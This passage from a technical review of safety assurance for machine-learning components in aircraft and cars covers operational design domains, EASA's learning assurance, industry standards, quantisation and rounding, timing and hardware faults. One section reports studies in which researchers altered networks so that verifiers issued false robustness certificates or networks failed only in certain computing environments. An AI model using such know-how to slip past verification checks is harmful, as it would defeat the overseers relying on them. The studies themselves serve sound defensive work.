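| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds | Constant |
| GPS error | None | Constant |

Much of the value of a table like this is that it is easy to criticise. It assumes that pilots react instantly, as earlier research did. If a pilot took 5 seconds to react while the aircraft approached each other at their maximum vertical rates, the gap would shrink by more than 800 feet in that time. The GPS assumption is also optimistic, and Werner and colleagues acknowledge that solar storms can cause larger errors. A reviewer can challenge both assumptions when they are listed in a table, but might not notice them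 inside a simulator.

The blank distributions are a more serious gap. EASA requires them because a measured error rate predicts performance in use only if the test inputs come from the same population as the inputs in use. The team explains that the column depends on the data and can be completed only after collection. But they also want the table to guide that collection, which requires specifying the distributions beforehand. If developers copy the distribution from their existing dataset, the data will look representative by definition. Records of real air traffic would be a better source.

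The format can't express conditions that depend on each other or change over time. The system-level table allows any altitude from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and any airspeed from 0 to 600 knots, so it includes an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with zero airspeed. The table also excludes "adverse" weather but doesn't define it. Its rules would require crews to switch off the collision warning in such weather, so someone needs to define it in terms of wind, ice or visibility.

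Even so, the pyCASX table is a clear improvement on a bare list of ranges. MLEAP, an earlier EASA research project, described the domain of an ACAS Xu network with six ranges and no units. Werner and colleagues criticise the missing units, but their own caption gives the speeds in feet per minute. That would limit aircraft to about 12 knots, so a training set that followed the caption would contain no aeroplane in normal flight. The ACAS Xu prototype uses feet per second, which gives a limit of about 710 knots.

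### EASA's learning assurance process

EASA's answer to the missing link between requirements and weights is learning assurance, a set of steps meant to give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA set out the steps in the first issue of its concept paper on AI:

1. Plan the process.
2. Define the component's requirements and architecture.
3. Collect and prepare the data.
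4. Choose the model type and the training method.
5. Train the model and compare versions.
6. Verify the trained model on data kept apart for the purpose.
7. Convert the trained model for its target hardware.
8. Verify the inference model, which is the converted version.
9. Check the data and the learning steps again.
10. Verify the whole component against the requirements from step 2.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending on the left and tests rising on the right. EASA's process is a W because developers go through this sequence twice, first to produce a verified trained model and then to put it on the hardware.

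EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), systems that reason from explicit rules, and automation with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on its opening chapters, reports that the proposal keeps the W-shaped process and treats the description of the operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer can show which requirement led to a conventional program's output, but can show only that a learned component's output occurred under conditions the developer had declared and tested. This evidence is weaker because it doesn't explain why the component gave the answer, but it gives investigators something to check after an accident.

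The proposed issue would also let a system that demonstrably makes flying safer qualify for an assurance level one lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The concept paper isn't binding. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had yet to respond to public comments on its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07.

### AMLAS and the industry standards

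EASA's steps tell a developer what to do. AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, concentrates on the argument the developer must be able to make afterwards. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a part of the safety case, a structured argument that the component is safe enough for its role. For the car at the crossing, the stages could look like this:

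| AMLAS stage | Question for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | What does the car's safety analysis require of the detector, and under what conditions? |
| Safety requirements | Which limits on performance and robustness would meet that need? |
| Data management | Are the images relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced? |
| Model learning | Do the choice of model and the training suit those requirements? |
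| Model verification | Does the model meet them on data its developers did not use? |
| Model deployment | Does it still meet them inside the car, and what happens when it fails? |

In the second stage, a developer must justify the step from the requirement that "the car hits nobody" to a figure such as a 10% miss rate. AMLAS requires that justification in writing but, like Forster and colleagues' certification scheme, doesn't provide the figure.

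The industry standard ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish in Europe as ED-324, is meant to give aviation companies an agreed way to develop learned components. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee's target of June 2026 has passed. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The 2025 draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use, and only up to assurance level C. Companies could use it for a sign detector that alerts the pilot or brakes the aircraft, but not for one that helps to steer. It adds a formal boundary around the model and the data processing it needs, so engineers can treat them as one unit in the aircraft's existing safety process. SAE International and EUROCAE also equate safety in machine learning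 with performance at set thresholds, but companies applying the standard would have to choose those thresholds.

Carmakers can already use ISO/PAS 8800:2024. ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists it alongside ISO 22440, a broader standard that is still a draft. "PAS" means publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Existing car standards cover faults in electronics and software, and functions that prove inadequate even when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this coverage to AI, with a life cycle from safety requirements and data to monitoring cars on the road.

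### General-purpose language models

All of these methods assume that someone can describe the inputs. People can type anything into a general-purpose language model, so its operational design domain has no natural boundary, and an average over "all requests" has no defined population. The same request may have many good answers, so testers have no single label to compare with. Local robustness is hard to define because a small change in wording can reverse the meaning, as when "do not descend" becomes "do descend". Developers can write rules such as "never invent a flight clearance", but a person or another model must decide whether a paragraph breaks the rule.

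*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining an operational design domain for each use of such a model. It compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no standard method exists for a "generic" vehicle. Developers showed one use, analysing safety reports, at EASA's September conference. If the model only has to sort reports into 12 categories, the population is the reports an airline receives, experts can label a sample, and average performance can be measured again.

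Even if the specification describes a narrow task, the model will still answer if someone pastes in a maintenance manual, so the surrounding software has to restrict what reaches it. A new version from the supplier may also behave differently on the same reports, in which case the airline has to repeat its tests. The draft of ARP6983 offers little help because it covers only supervised learning, and developers also train these models by other methods. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

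Proposed Issue 03 would allow language models only under strict limits on criticality, according to the commentary on it. Another option is to rely on the model less by checking its outputs. EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a 2026 paper on AI in safety-critical work, cites a similar proposal by Bloomfield and Rushby to pair a weakly assured component with a strongly assured guard that checks it as it runs. Such checking works well where it is easier than producing the answer. A simple program can confirm that a proposed altitude is within permitted limits, but an expert who must reread every safety report to check its category saves little time by using the model.

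## When a trained model is converted to run on a chip

Developers usually train and test a model on powerful workstations. A car or aircraft carries a smaller computer with less memory and power, so engineers convert the trained model into an inference model that this computer can run. The two models are separate programs and can produce different outputs for the same image, so a miss rate measured on the trained model, or a rule proved for it, may not hold for the inference model.

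### The steps from trained model to inference model

Engineers first export the model as a graph of operations, such as "multiply by these weights" or "replace negative numbers with zero". They save the graph in a format that other tools can read, like the widely used ONNX. A compiler then turns the graph into instructions for the chip and rearranges operations to save time. For instance, if one layer multiplies its inputs by weights and the next multiplies the results by a constant, the compiler can multiply the weights by the constant in advance and drop the second step.

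Many conversions also include quantisation, which means storing and computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 shrinks a model with 10 million weights from 40 megabytes to 10.

| Step | Does the computed function change? |
|---|---|
| Export | It shouldn't, but it can if two tools interpret an operation differently |
| Compilation and reordering | Not in exact arithmetic, but the last digits of the results can change |
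| Quantisation | Yes, because nearly every weight moves to a nearby value |
| Running on the chip | The last digits can depend on the arithmetic units, the mathematical libraries and how the chip divides up the work |

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX, a format for exporting trained models, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation described convolution, the main operation in many image detectors, in one sentence without a formula. For the details of some operations, it referred readers to training libraries such as PyTorch. A working group has started on a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

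### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer that keeps three digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4, which total 1,008. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

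Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example equivalent to this sum:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculating 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, because the intermediate sum, 16,777,217, needs one more binary digit of precision than the format has. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, both orders give 1.

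One unit in a neural network may add up hundreds of products. A graphics processor splits these additions among parallel circuits, and their order can vary from run to run. As a result, the same model on the same chip may give slightly different scores for the same image.

### An answer that flips at 8 bits

Quantisation causes larger changes. One simple scheme divides the largest weight by 127 to get a step size, then stores each weight as a whole number of steps. Suppose a toy classifier has two inputs and calculates a score for "sign" and a score for "no sign", each by multiplying the inputs by two weights and adding the results. Its largest weight is 1.27, so the step is 0.01. For the input (1, 1), each score is just the sum of its weights:

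| Label | Trained weights | Score | Stored integers | Converted weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1.270 and 0.304 | 1.574 | 127 and 30 | 1.27 and 0.30 | 1.57 |
| No sign | 0.816 and 0.756 | 1.572 | 82 and 76 | 0.82 and 0.76 | 1.58 |

The trained model finds a sign that the converted model misses, even though the conversion worked correctly and rounding moved no weight by more than half a step. The trained model's two scores were so close that the rounding changed which one was higher.

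### When the label cannot change

Suppose conversion shifts each score by at most δ. In the worst case, the winning score falls by δ and its closest rival rises by δ, which reduces the lead by 2δ. The label therefore stays the same whenever:

winning score − next highest score > 2δ

In the toy classifier, each weight moves by at most 0.005, so for the input (1, 1) each score moves by at most 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. A lead above 0.02 would have guaranteed that the label stayed the same, but the lead was only 0.002. For the input (1, 0), each score moves by at most 0.005 and the lead is 0.454, so the label cannot change.

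The label can stay the same after conversion even when the lead is below 2δ. For the input (1, 0.97), the lead is about 0.016, just under 2δ, and the converted model still detects the sign. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it allows for the worst shift in both scores at once.

Engineers can use the condition to calculate an upper bound on the miss rate after conversion. Suppose the trained sign detector misses the sign in 9.5% of the test images and finds it in another 2% with a lead of 2δ or less. The inference model can then miss the sign in at most 11.5% of the same images. Its miss rate may well stay under the 10% limit, but engineers have to run the model on those images to find out.

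### Bounding δ or estimating it

The toy classifier has one layer, so anyone can work out δ by hand. In a deep network, each layer passes its errors on to the next. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, bounds the effect of rounding with a recurrence:

D(k) = α(k) × D(k−1) + β(k)

D(k) is the largest possible error after layer k, α(k) is the most that the layer can magnify an error it receives, and β(k) is the most that its own rounding can add. The input has no error, so D(0) is zero. If every layer can double an error and add 0.001, the bound after ten layers is 1.023, more than a thousand times what any single layer adds. The real error is usually far smaller, since errors partly cancel and few inputs trigger the worst case in every layer, so a correct bound can still be too large to be useful.

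Murray's recurrence covers floating-point rounding for any order of additions, but it assumes that the weights stay the same. Quantisation changes the weights, so β would have to be larger to account for that change.

The alternative is to run both models on the same images and record the largest difference between their scores. This difference is only an estimate, because an untested image could exceed it. If 26,393 independent images, the size of Pai's test set, all stay within some δ, engineers can conclude with 99.9% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 3,800 images from the same conditions exceed it. This is enough for a requirement on the average miss rate, but it cannot support a proof about every possible input, and an attacker would look for the inputs that the test left out.

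### Proofs that failed for the network as executed

Most programs that prove properties of neural networks treat the network as a function in exact arithmetic. Murray tested whether this assumption matters for a program that certifies local robustness. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the top label's lead over the others can change as the image changes. If the lead at an image exceeds L × ε, every image within distance ε must get the same label. Murray and two colleagues had already proved the certifier correct, and it makes no rounding errors of its own.

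Even so, Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, which ran in 32-bit arithmetic. In each case, the certifier had approved an image, but the classifier gave a different label to a second image within the certified distance. The search stopped after finding 30 such pairs per classifier. The distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 that the certifier's developers had used to evaluate these classifiers. At those standard distances, a search starting from ordinary test images found no false certificates.

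Murray then added large constants to the weights. These cancel out almost perfectly in exact arithmetic but cause large rounding errors when the network runs. The altered classifier for handwritten digits still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. In the altered versions of the other two classifiers, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false. These figures are minimums because the search could have missed some false certificates.

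Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. They started with a digit classifier that was 98.11% accurate. One altered version kept that accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but got 0.11% of images right in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's output depended on the order in which numbers were added. On the same graphics processor with the same software, it was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one.

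The team ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the first 100 test images. All ten caught the network sensitive to the number of images, but none reliably caught the one sensitive to precision, or a third in which only a few unusual orders of addition cause the bad behaviour. The third network's bad behaviour never appeared in the eight environments the team tried, so that result is more a warning about what the verifiers guarantee than a demonstration of failure in use.

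All the failures at realistic distances came from networks that someone had tampered with. Murray's results suggest that rounding is unlikely to matter much for an honestly trained network in 32-bit arithmetic. But a company that buys or downloads a model can't assume it was trained honestly, and the certifier's output didn't show which networks had been altered. Quantisation also introduces much larger errors than 32-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits can change a weight by 0.4% of the largest weight, about 66,000 times the largest relative error of a single 32-bit rounding.

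The proofs in both studies rely on the domain assumption that arithmetic is exact, which doesn't hold on the chip. The proofs are valid, but they don't establish that the running system meets the requirement.

### Proving the property with rounding included

A verifier can allow for conversion by proving that the right label leads by more than 2δ, rather than by any amount, throughout the neighbourhood in the trained model. Murray's certifier similarly requires the lead to exceed L × ε plus two allowances for rounding, one at the original image and one at the altered image. It rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had shown to be false, and it takes a few milliseconds per image.

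However, the method certifies fewer images. The proportion certified fell only from 95.74% to 95.50% for the digit classifier, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, because worst-case bounds grow with the size of the input relative to the change being certified. Murray raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95% by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual errors. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no images. It also covers only fairly simple networks, and although a computer has checked the mathematics, nobody has formally verified the program that applies it.

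Engineers can instead verify the quantised network directly. One advantage is that whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. An 8-bit integer only holds values from −128 to 127, so chips usually add up the products in 32 bits, which leaves room for more than 130,000 of the largest products. Quantisation introduces a large error, but that error is the same on every run, and quantisation can remove the small errors that vary between runs. However, the solver has to represent every rounding step, and engineers have to repeat the proof whenever they change the conversion.

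### Searching for a quantisation that keeps the labels

The number of bits is itself a design choice, and different layers can use different numbers. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, automate the choice with a loop:

1. A search program proposes a number of bits for each layer, keeping the total as low as possible while giving the original labels on a list of example inputs.
2. A verifier looks for an input, within chosen regions, that the original and quantised networks label differently.
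3. If it finds one, the program adds that input to the list and searches again. If there is none, the loop ends.

The method found solutions for five ACAS Xu networks within minutes, using 5 to 14 bits per layer. For two small digit classifiers, it succeeded when only 10 of the 784 pixels could vary, but ran out of time when all of them could. Every successful run accepted the first proposal, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the loop uses rejected proposals to make better ones.

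The guarantee of equivalence is also limited. Matos and colleagues checked only a region around one example for each label. The quantised version of a network that identifies iris flowers passed all of these checks, yet its accuracy was 83.33%, compared with 93.33% for the original. The verified code did its arithmetic in 64-bit floating point and rounded only the weights and the constants added to each sum, so a chip that uses integer arithmetic throughout would need its own check.

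### Repeating the tests on the target

Rerunning the original tests on the actual hardware avoids most of these assumptions, because the test includes whatever the compiler and chip do. It can also be quick. At 20 milliseconds per image, a computer processes 26,393 recorded images in about 9 minutes. Replaying 12 images for each of 34,500 approaches to a sign, roughly the number needed to test Pai's whole component, would take a little over two hours.

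Collecting the test images takes much more work than replaying them, but reusing them can bias the result. If a team tries twenty conversions and keeps the one with the fewest misses, it has used the test images to choose the model, so the result will look better than it should. Keeping a separate set for the final check avoids this. The team also has to rerun the tests after any change to the compiler, the libraries or the chip. Even the number of images processed at once should match the number used in deployment, as the graphics processor result showed.

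### What EASA asks for

EASA's learning assurance process has two steps for conversion, trained model implementation and inference model verification. In the first, developers identify every transformation made after training and assess its effect on the model's behaviour and performance. They build the inference model under the usual assurance processes for airborne software and hardware. They also have to show that the transformations haven't harmed the properties they verified earlier, and to examine how the training computer differs from the target computer. In the second step, they evaluate the inference model's performance on the test data and check its stability and robustness.

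The draft standard ED-324 has a similar aim, which *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) calls "semantics preservation", meaning that running the model on the final hardware should preserve the behaviour of the trained one. Neither EASA nor the draft tells developers exactly how to show this. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a study from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose a method. The draft standard calls for a written description of the model between training and implementation, and they distinguish four levels of detail for it:

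| Level | What the description specifies |
|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formulas |
| 1 | Also the number formats, and what happens when a result doesn't fit |
| 2 | Also the order of every operation, and how to approximate functions such as exponentials |
| 3 | Also the hardware units and registers to use, so that both models give identical outputs |

Level 3 would make δ zero, but it ties the model to one chip and one set of tools. At a lower level, developers have to leave a margin for the difference. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a sign, and its error may be at most 5 metres. If the trained model's largest error on the test data is 4.2 metres, conversion may change its answers by up to 0.8 metres. If the largest error is already 5 metres, the inference model has to reproduce the trained one exactly. For a classifier, the method recalculates accuracy with the scores shifted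 by the permitted amount, to account for images whose top score is only slightly ahead of the next.

Valot and colleagues argue that developers who preserve the properties in this way don't have to redo all the earlier verification. They report that converted models in several industrial examples could keep the required properties, even at lower precision or on embedded hardware. The argument works for the quantities they consider, such as accuracy and average error on a dataset. But they define the permitted difference δ only over the images in that dataset, so a proof of local robustness would still need a δ that holds for every image in the neighbourhood.

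## Requirements on the chip itself

An inference model that gives the same answers as the trained model can still fail in use if its chip produces results too late or a hardware fault corrupts the calculation. Engineers therefore also need limits on the chip's timing and faults, which they derive from the system requirement, as they do with a miss rate.

### From braking distance to deadline

Pai's figures for the taxiing aircraft leave 1.22 seconds for detection, or about 0.1 seconds for each of the 12 images. The time per image depends on the distance at which detection starts (d), the speed (v), the pilot's reaction time (r), the deceleration (a) and the number of images (n):

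time per image = (d/v − r − v/(2a)) / n

The chip's deadline is therefore sensitive to assumptions about the pilot and the tarmac. If the pilot needs 4 seconds to react instead of 3, the chip has only about 0.02 seconds per image. If wet tarmac reduces the deceleration from 6 to 4 metres per second squared, it has about 0.05 seconds per image.

Engineers also need one limit on the rate and another on the delay. A chip that works on several images at once could produce ten answers a second but deliver each one half a second after its image. If the camera takes an image every 0.1 seconds, it takes the twelfth 1.1 seconds after the first. The system then has about 0.12 seconds to prepare that image, run the model, count the hits and issue the warning.

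A late answer has the same effect as a missed sign. If the model misses 10% of images and 3% of its correct detections arrive too late, the effective miss rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97, or 12.7%. The component can miss at most 12.4% and still meet its safety target, so it fails even though the model passes its accuracy test.

### Worst-case execution time

Small computers can process ten images a second when running nothing else. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested six image classifiers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power board with a graphics processor (GPU). The slowest sustained 33 images a second and the fastest 134. But a safety argument needs the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on given hardware for any input and any starting state of the machine.

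Nobody can measure that directly, because the worst combination may never come up in testing, so analysts calculate an upper bound. They divide the program into blocks, bound the number of clock cycles each block can take, and find the path with the highest total. If a 200-cycle block leads to either a 500-cycle block or a 300-cycle one, the bound is 700 cycles. Ordinary neural networks suit this part of the analysis because they perform the same operations for every image.

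It is hard to bound how long each operation takes. Fetching a weight from memory inside the processor takes a few cycles, but fetching it from external memory takes far longer, and longer still if another device is using that memory. On the Jetson boards, the GPU, the main processor and the other accelerators all share the external memory. Suppose a model makes a million fetches that take 10 nanoseconds each, for a total of 10 milliseconds. If three other devices can each go first every time, the bound rises to 40 milliseconds, although this worst case may never occur. *DARIS* (2025), which presents a GPU scheduler, observes that methods based on worst-case prediction often waste computing capacity or give overly pessimistic estimates.

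Some processors also have timing anomalies, in which a faster step makes the whole program slower. For example, data that arrives early may let a less urgent task occupy a unit that a more urgent one needs a moment later. Adding up the worst-case times of the separate steps then doesn't give a safe bound on the program's total running time.

Analysts also need to know how the chip schedules its work, which manufacturers often keep secret. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) reports significant slowdowns and variation when programs share a GPU, and says the closed platform makes the problem worse. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) analyses an open design, modelling an accelerator as a source of memory requests and modelling its microcontroller separately if it has one.

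Partitioning a chip between programs reduces interference but doesn't always prevent it. Martín and colleagues ran two copies of a network side by side, one at its maximum rate and the other at a gradually rising rate, and counted the first copy's missed deadlines. On a large data-centre GPU with hardware partitions, a medium-sized network missed almost none. On the Orin Nano, they reserved half of the GPU's computing units for each copy, but this didn't isolate the copies. Together, they drew nearly 20 watts, the board's maximum, and the clock repeatedly dropped to about half speed. The largest network processed only 18 images a second on half the GPU, so at half the clock speed it would process about nine, too few for the sign detector. On a board with a higher power limit, most of the missed deadlines disappeared, so a timing requirement on the model may lead to a requirement on the power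 supply.

*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) found that a program on an Orin sometimes ran slower when the shared cache, a small fast memory, was divided than when it was not.

Martín and colleagues accepted a rate as stable after three batches of 1,000 images with no missed deadline. Even if those 3,000 results were independent, the true proportion of late answers could be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. They aren't independent, because a drop in clock speed delays every image until the speed recovers, so twelve images of the same sign could all be late.

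Engineers can also design the chip to make the bound easier to calculate. In Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues' *MultiVic* (2025), each processor core can access only its own memory, and a managing core copies data in and out on a schedule fixed in advance. External memory is the only source of variation in timing, and the schedule reserves enough time for its slowest response. The design works only for networks whose data movements don't depend on the image.

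Predictability has so far made computation slow. The team built the design on a reprogrammable chip running at 100 megahertz, and the best version took about 7.3 seconds to multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices. A purpose-built chip would be much faster. Run times varied very little over 100 runs, which supports the design but doesn't replace the calculated bound.

### What a flipped bit does

A chip that is fast enough can still produce wrong results. Radiation can flip a stored bit, and wear can leave a wire stuck at one value. Engineers call these random hardware faults, in contrast to design errors, which are present in every copy of the chip.

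The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the chip stores numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction, and its size is (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127). For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is zero and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the weight becomes 2^127. An 8-bit integer weight can't change nearly as much. If each step is worth 0.01, the chip stores 0.50 as the integer 50, and flipping the top bit gives −78, so the weight becomes −0.78.

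| Stored weight | Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in 32 bits | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 0.5 in 32 bits | Lowest fraction bit | About 0.50000006 |
| 2.0 in 32 bits | Top exponent bit | 0 |
| 0.50 in 8 bits | Top bit | −0.78 |

Engineers use statistical fault injection to estimate how many faults cause failures by simulating a sample of them. The effect of flipping a bit depends on the stored value. For example, flipping the same bit makes 0.5 enormous but turns 2.0 into zero. *TreeFI* (2026) criticises existing methods for ignoring this dependence. Its method groups values that a flip affects similarly and simulates more faults in the groups that matter most for the estimate.

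Storing weights in 8 bits doesn't protect the whole calculation. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated single bit flips in an accelerator that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in 32-bit registers called accumulators. Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the model's label, but flips in the accumulators changed it up to about 25% of the time for a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits. Accumulators are more vulnerable because they can hold much larger numbers and keep a running total for many cycles, which leaves more time for a fault to occur.

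The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of register. For LeNet, a different network reading the same digits, the worst figure was about 2.5%. For a version of LeNet trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it was up to 30%. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the difference to accuracy, which was 98.6% for the digits and 70.8% for the photographs. This is plausible because a less certain model has smaller gaps between its labels' scores. But they tested only three small networks, and they injected the faults deliberately, so the percentages don't measure how often faults occur.

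Faults in a GPU's logic follow a different pattern. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated wires stuck at 0 or 1 in a data-centre GPU. They found about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, in which the chip gives a wrong result without warning. Of the 600 million corrupted values, 50.68% became zero and 48.31% were wrong but looked like ordinary numbers. Only 1.01% were infinite or invalid, the values that simple software checks look for. These checks may catch more than 1% of faults, because one fault can corrupt many values and a check needs only one invalid value to detect it.

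Fewer than 40% of the altered numbers had just one flipped bit, and exponent bits changed least often. Flipping one exponent bit is therefore a poor model of a broken circuit, though it is a fair test for radiation striking memory.

How long a fault lasts also matters for the sign detector. A bit flip in an accumulator affects one image, and the other 11 can make up for it. A bit flip in a stored weight affects every image until the computer reloads the weights, so the model could miss the sign in all 12, even if 6 hits are required. Reloading the weights from protected storage before each taxi helps with this kind of fault.

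### Setting a limit on faults and meeting it

Engineers combine these percentages with the rate at which faults occur:

dangerous failure rate = fault rate × share of faults that matter × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of dangerous faults that a safety mechanism catches before they do harm. For example, a model's 10 million 8-bit weights occupy 80 megabits of memory. If each megabit suffers 1,000 bit flips per billion hours, the memory has 80,000 flips per billion hours, or one every 12,500 hours. If 5% of flips would cause a dangerous answer and the safety mechanism catches 99% of those, the dangerous failure rate is 40 per billion hours.

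ISO 26262 sets hardware targets for carmakers. The hardware should cause fewer than 10 violations of a level D safety goal per billion hours, or fewer than 100 for a level C goal. The imaginary memory would therefore miss the level D target by itself and use up 40% of the level C allowance. The standard also has a target for single faults, which at level D is that at least 99% of the hardware's failure rate should come from faults that are harmless alone or that a safety mechanism covers.

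Error-correcting memory is the usual protection for stored weights. It keeps check bits alongside the data, each recording whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If a bit flips, the groups that no longer match their check bits identify the faulty bit, and the memory flips it back. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, and can correct any single flip and detect any two within those 72 bits.

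Arithmetic units need a different check. Suppose a layer has the weights (2, 3) for one output and (4, 1) for another. For the input (5, 6), the outputs are 28 and 26, which add up to 54. The chip can also store the sums of the weights, (6, 4), and multiply them by the same input, which gives 30 + 24 = 54. If a fault turns the 28 into 60, the totals differ and the chip can repeat the calculation. Jonckers and colleagues recommend a low-overhead check of this type. It is exact for integers, but in floating-point arithmetic engineers have to allow a small difference for rounding, so a small fault could go undetected. Repeating a calculation also takes time, so the deadline has to allow for that.

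A more expensive option is to duplicate the hardware. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting a fault by comparing two copies doubles the cost, and correcting it by majority vote triples it. Identical copies of the same model catch random faults but not the model's own mistakes, such as missing a badly lit sign, because every copy makes them. Martín and colleagues cite an ISO/IEC technical report that proposes voting among different networks, which can help with both problems if the networks tend to fail on different images. Running them on a single GPU saves hardware, but one fault can then affect all of them. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, faults in the GPU's control logic often corrupted 20–75% of the output of one of its processing blocks.

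### Where the hardware standards fit badly

Part 11 of ISO 26262 explains how to apply the standard to chips, including how to estimate a chip's basic failure rate, analyse causes that could disable several parts at once, and inject faults to measure diagnostic coverage. A chip maker often doesn't know which car will use its chip, so it states its assumptions about how the chip will be used, and the carmaker has to check them.

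This arrangement works well for a brake controller, whose designers can say which wrong outputs are dangerous. For a neural network accelerator, that depends on the customer's model. In experiments by Jonckers and colleagues, the same accumulators were about ten times as sensitive to faults when running one digit-recognition model as when running another. If the chip maker classified faults using the more robust model, the carmaker couldn't rely on the resulting figures for the other model, and retraining a model could change the figures again.

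One solution is for the chip maker to count every undetected wrong number as dangerous, whether or not it would change a label. This limit would hold for any model, but it would be stricter than necessary because many wrong numbers are harmless. The customer would then pay for protection the model may not need.

Aviation's counterpart is DO-254, a guideline from 2000 for airborne electronic hardware. Developers write down the requirements for a hardware item, trace them through the design, and verify that the finished item meets them, with more demanding analysis at assurance levels A and B. As with the software guidelines, developers must work rigorously but don't have to estimate the probability of design errors. They estimate the probabilities of random failures in the separate safety assessment, and Pai's fault tree includes these failures as a separate event.

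A developer can trace the requirement "multiply these two numbers and add the result" down to the circuit, but not "detect the sign", because that depends on weights the circuit only loads. Full compliance with DO-254 would therefore show that the accelerator calculates correctly, but showing that the model detects signs correctly would require other evidence. DO-254 also relies on design records, which the buyer of a commercial GPU usually can't get.

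### Proving that a circuit meets its specification

Designers describe a circuit in a hardware description language, which states how its registers change at each clock cycle. For an accelerator's basic unit, a formal specification could be:

new total = old total + input × weight

An 8-bit input, an 8-bit weight and a 32-bit total have 2^48 possible combinations. A simulator that checked a million per second would need about nine years to check them all. A solver instead builds a formula that is true only when the circuit's output differs from the specification. If no combination makes the formula true, the circuit matches the specification for every combination.

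Rules about behaviour over time, such as "every request gets a reply within ten cycles", need another step because a circuit's response depends on what happened before. A model checker is a program that searches every state a circuit can reach for one that breaks the rule. It can also prove the rule by induction, showing that the rule holds when the circuit starts and that no cycle can break it. A hundred 32-bit registers have 2^3,200 possible states, so engineers usually verify one module at a time and write down what they assume about its neighbours.

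The proof applies to the description, not to the finished chip. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (Speith, Speith and colleagues, 2023) explains that a synthesis tool converts the description into circuit elements, stripping out its labels and structure, and a factory then makes the chip. For complex circuits, the tool may produce a different result on every run. Engineers therefore also need to check that the converted circuit matches the description and test each manufactured chip for defects.

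Even a perfect proof shows only that the chip executes the model as specified. If the weights make the detector miss children in fog, a correct chip will miss the same children. The proof is still useful because it lets engineers trust tests they run on a software copy of the chip. But it normally assumes that bits don't flip by themselves, so it can't replace protection against random faults.

### A security requirement as an access rule

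Security requirements can also be written as rules about signals. An accelerator should accept instructions only from authorised software, because an intruder who controls its memory access could read or alter a model's weights. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has made public. Language models helped identify the threat and write the tests.

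The team concentrated on the module that receives configuration requests and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. A checkable form of the requirement is:

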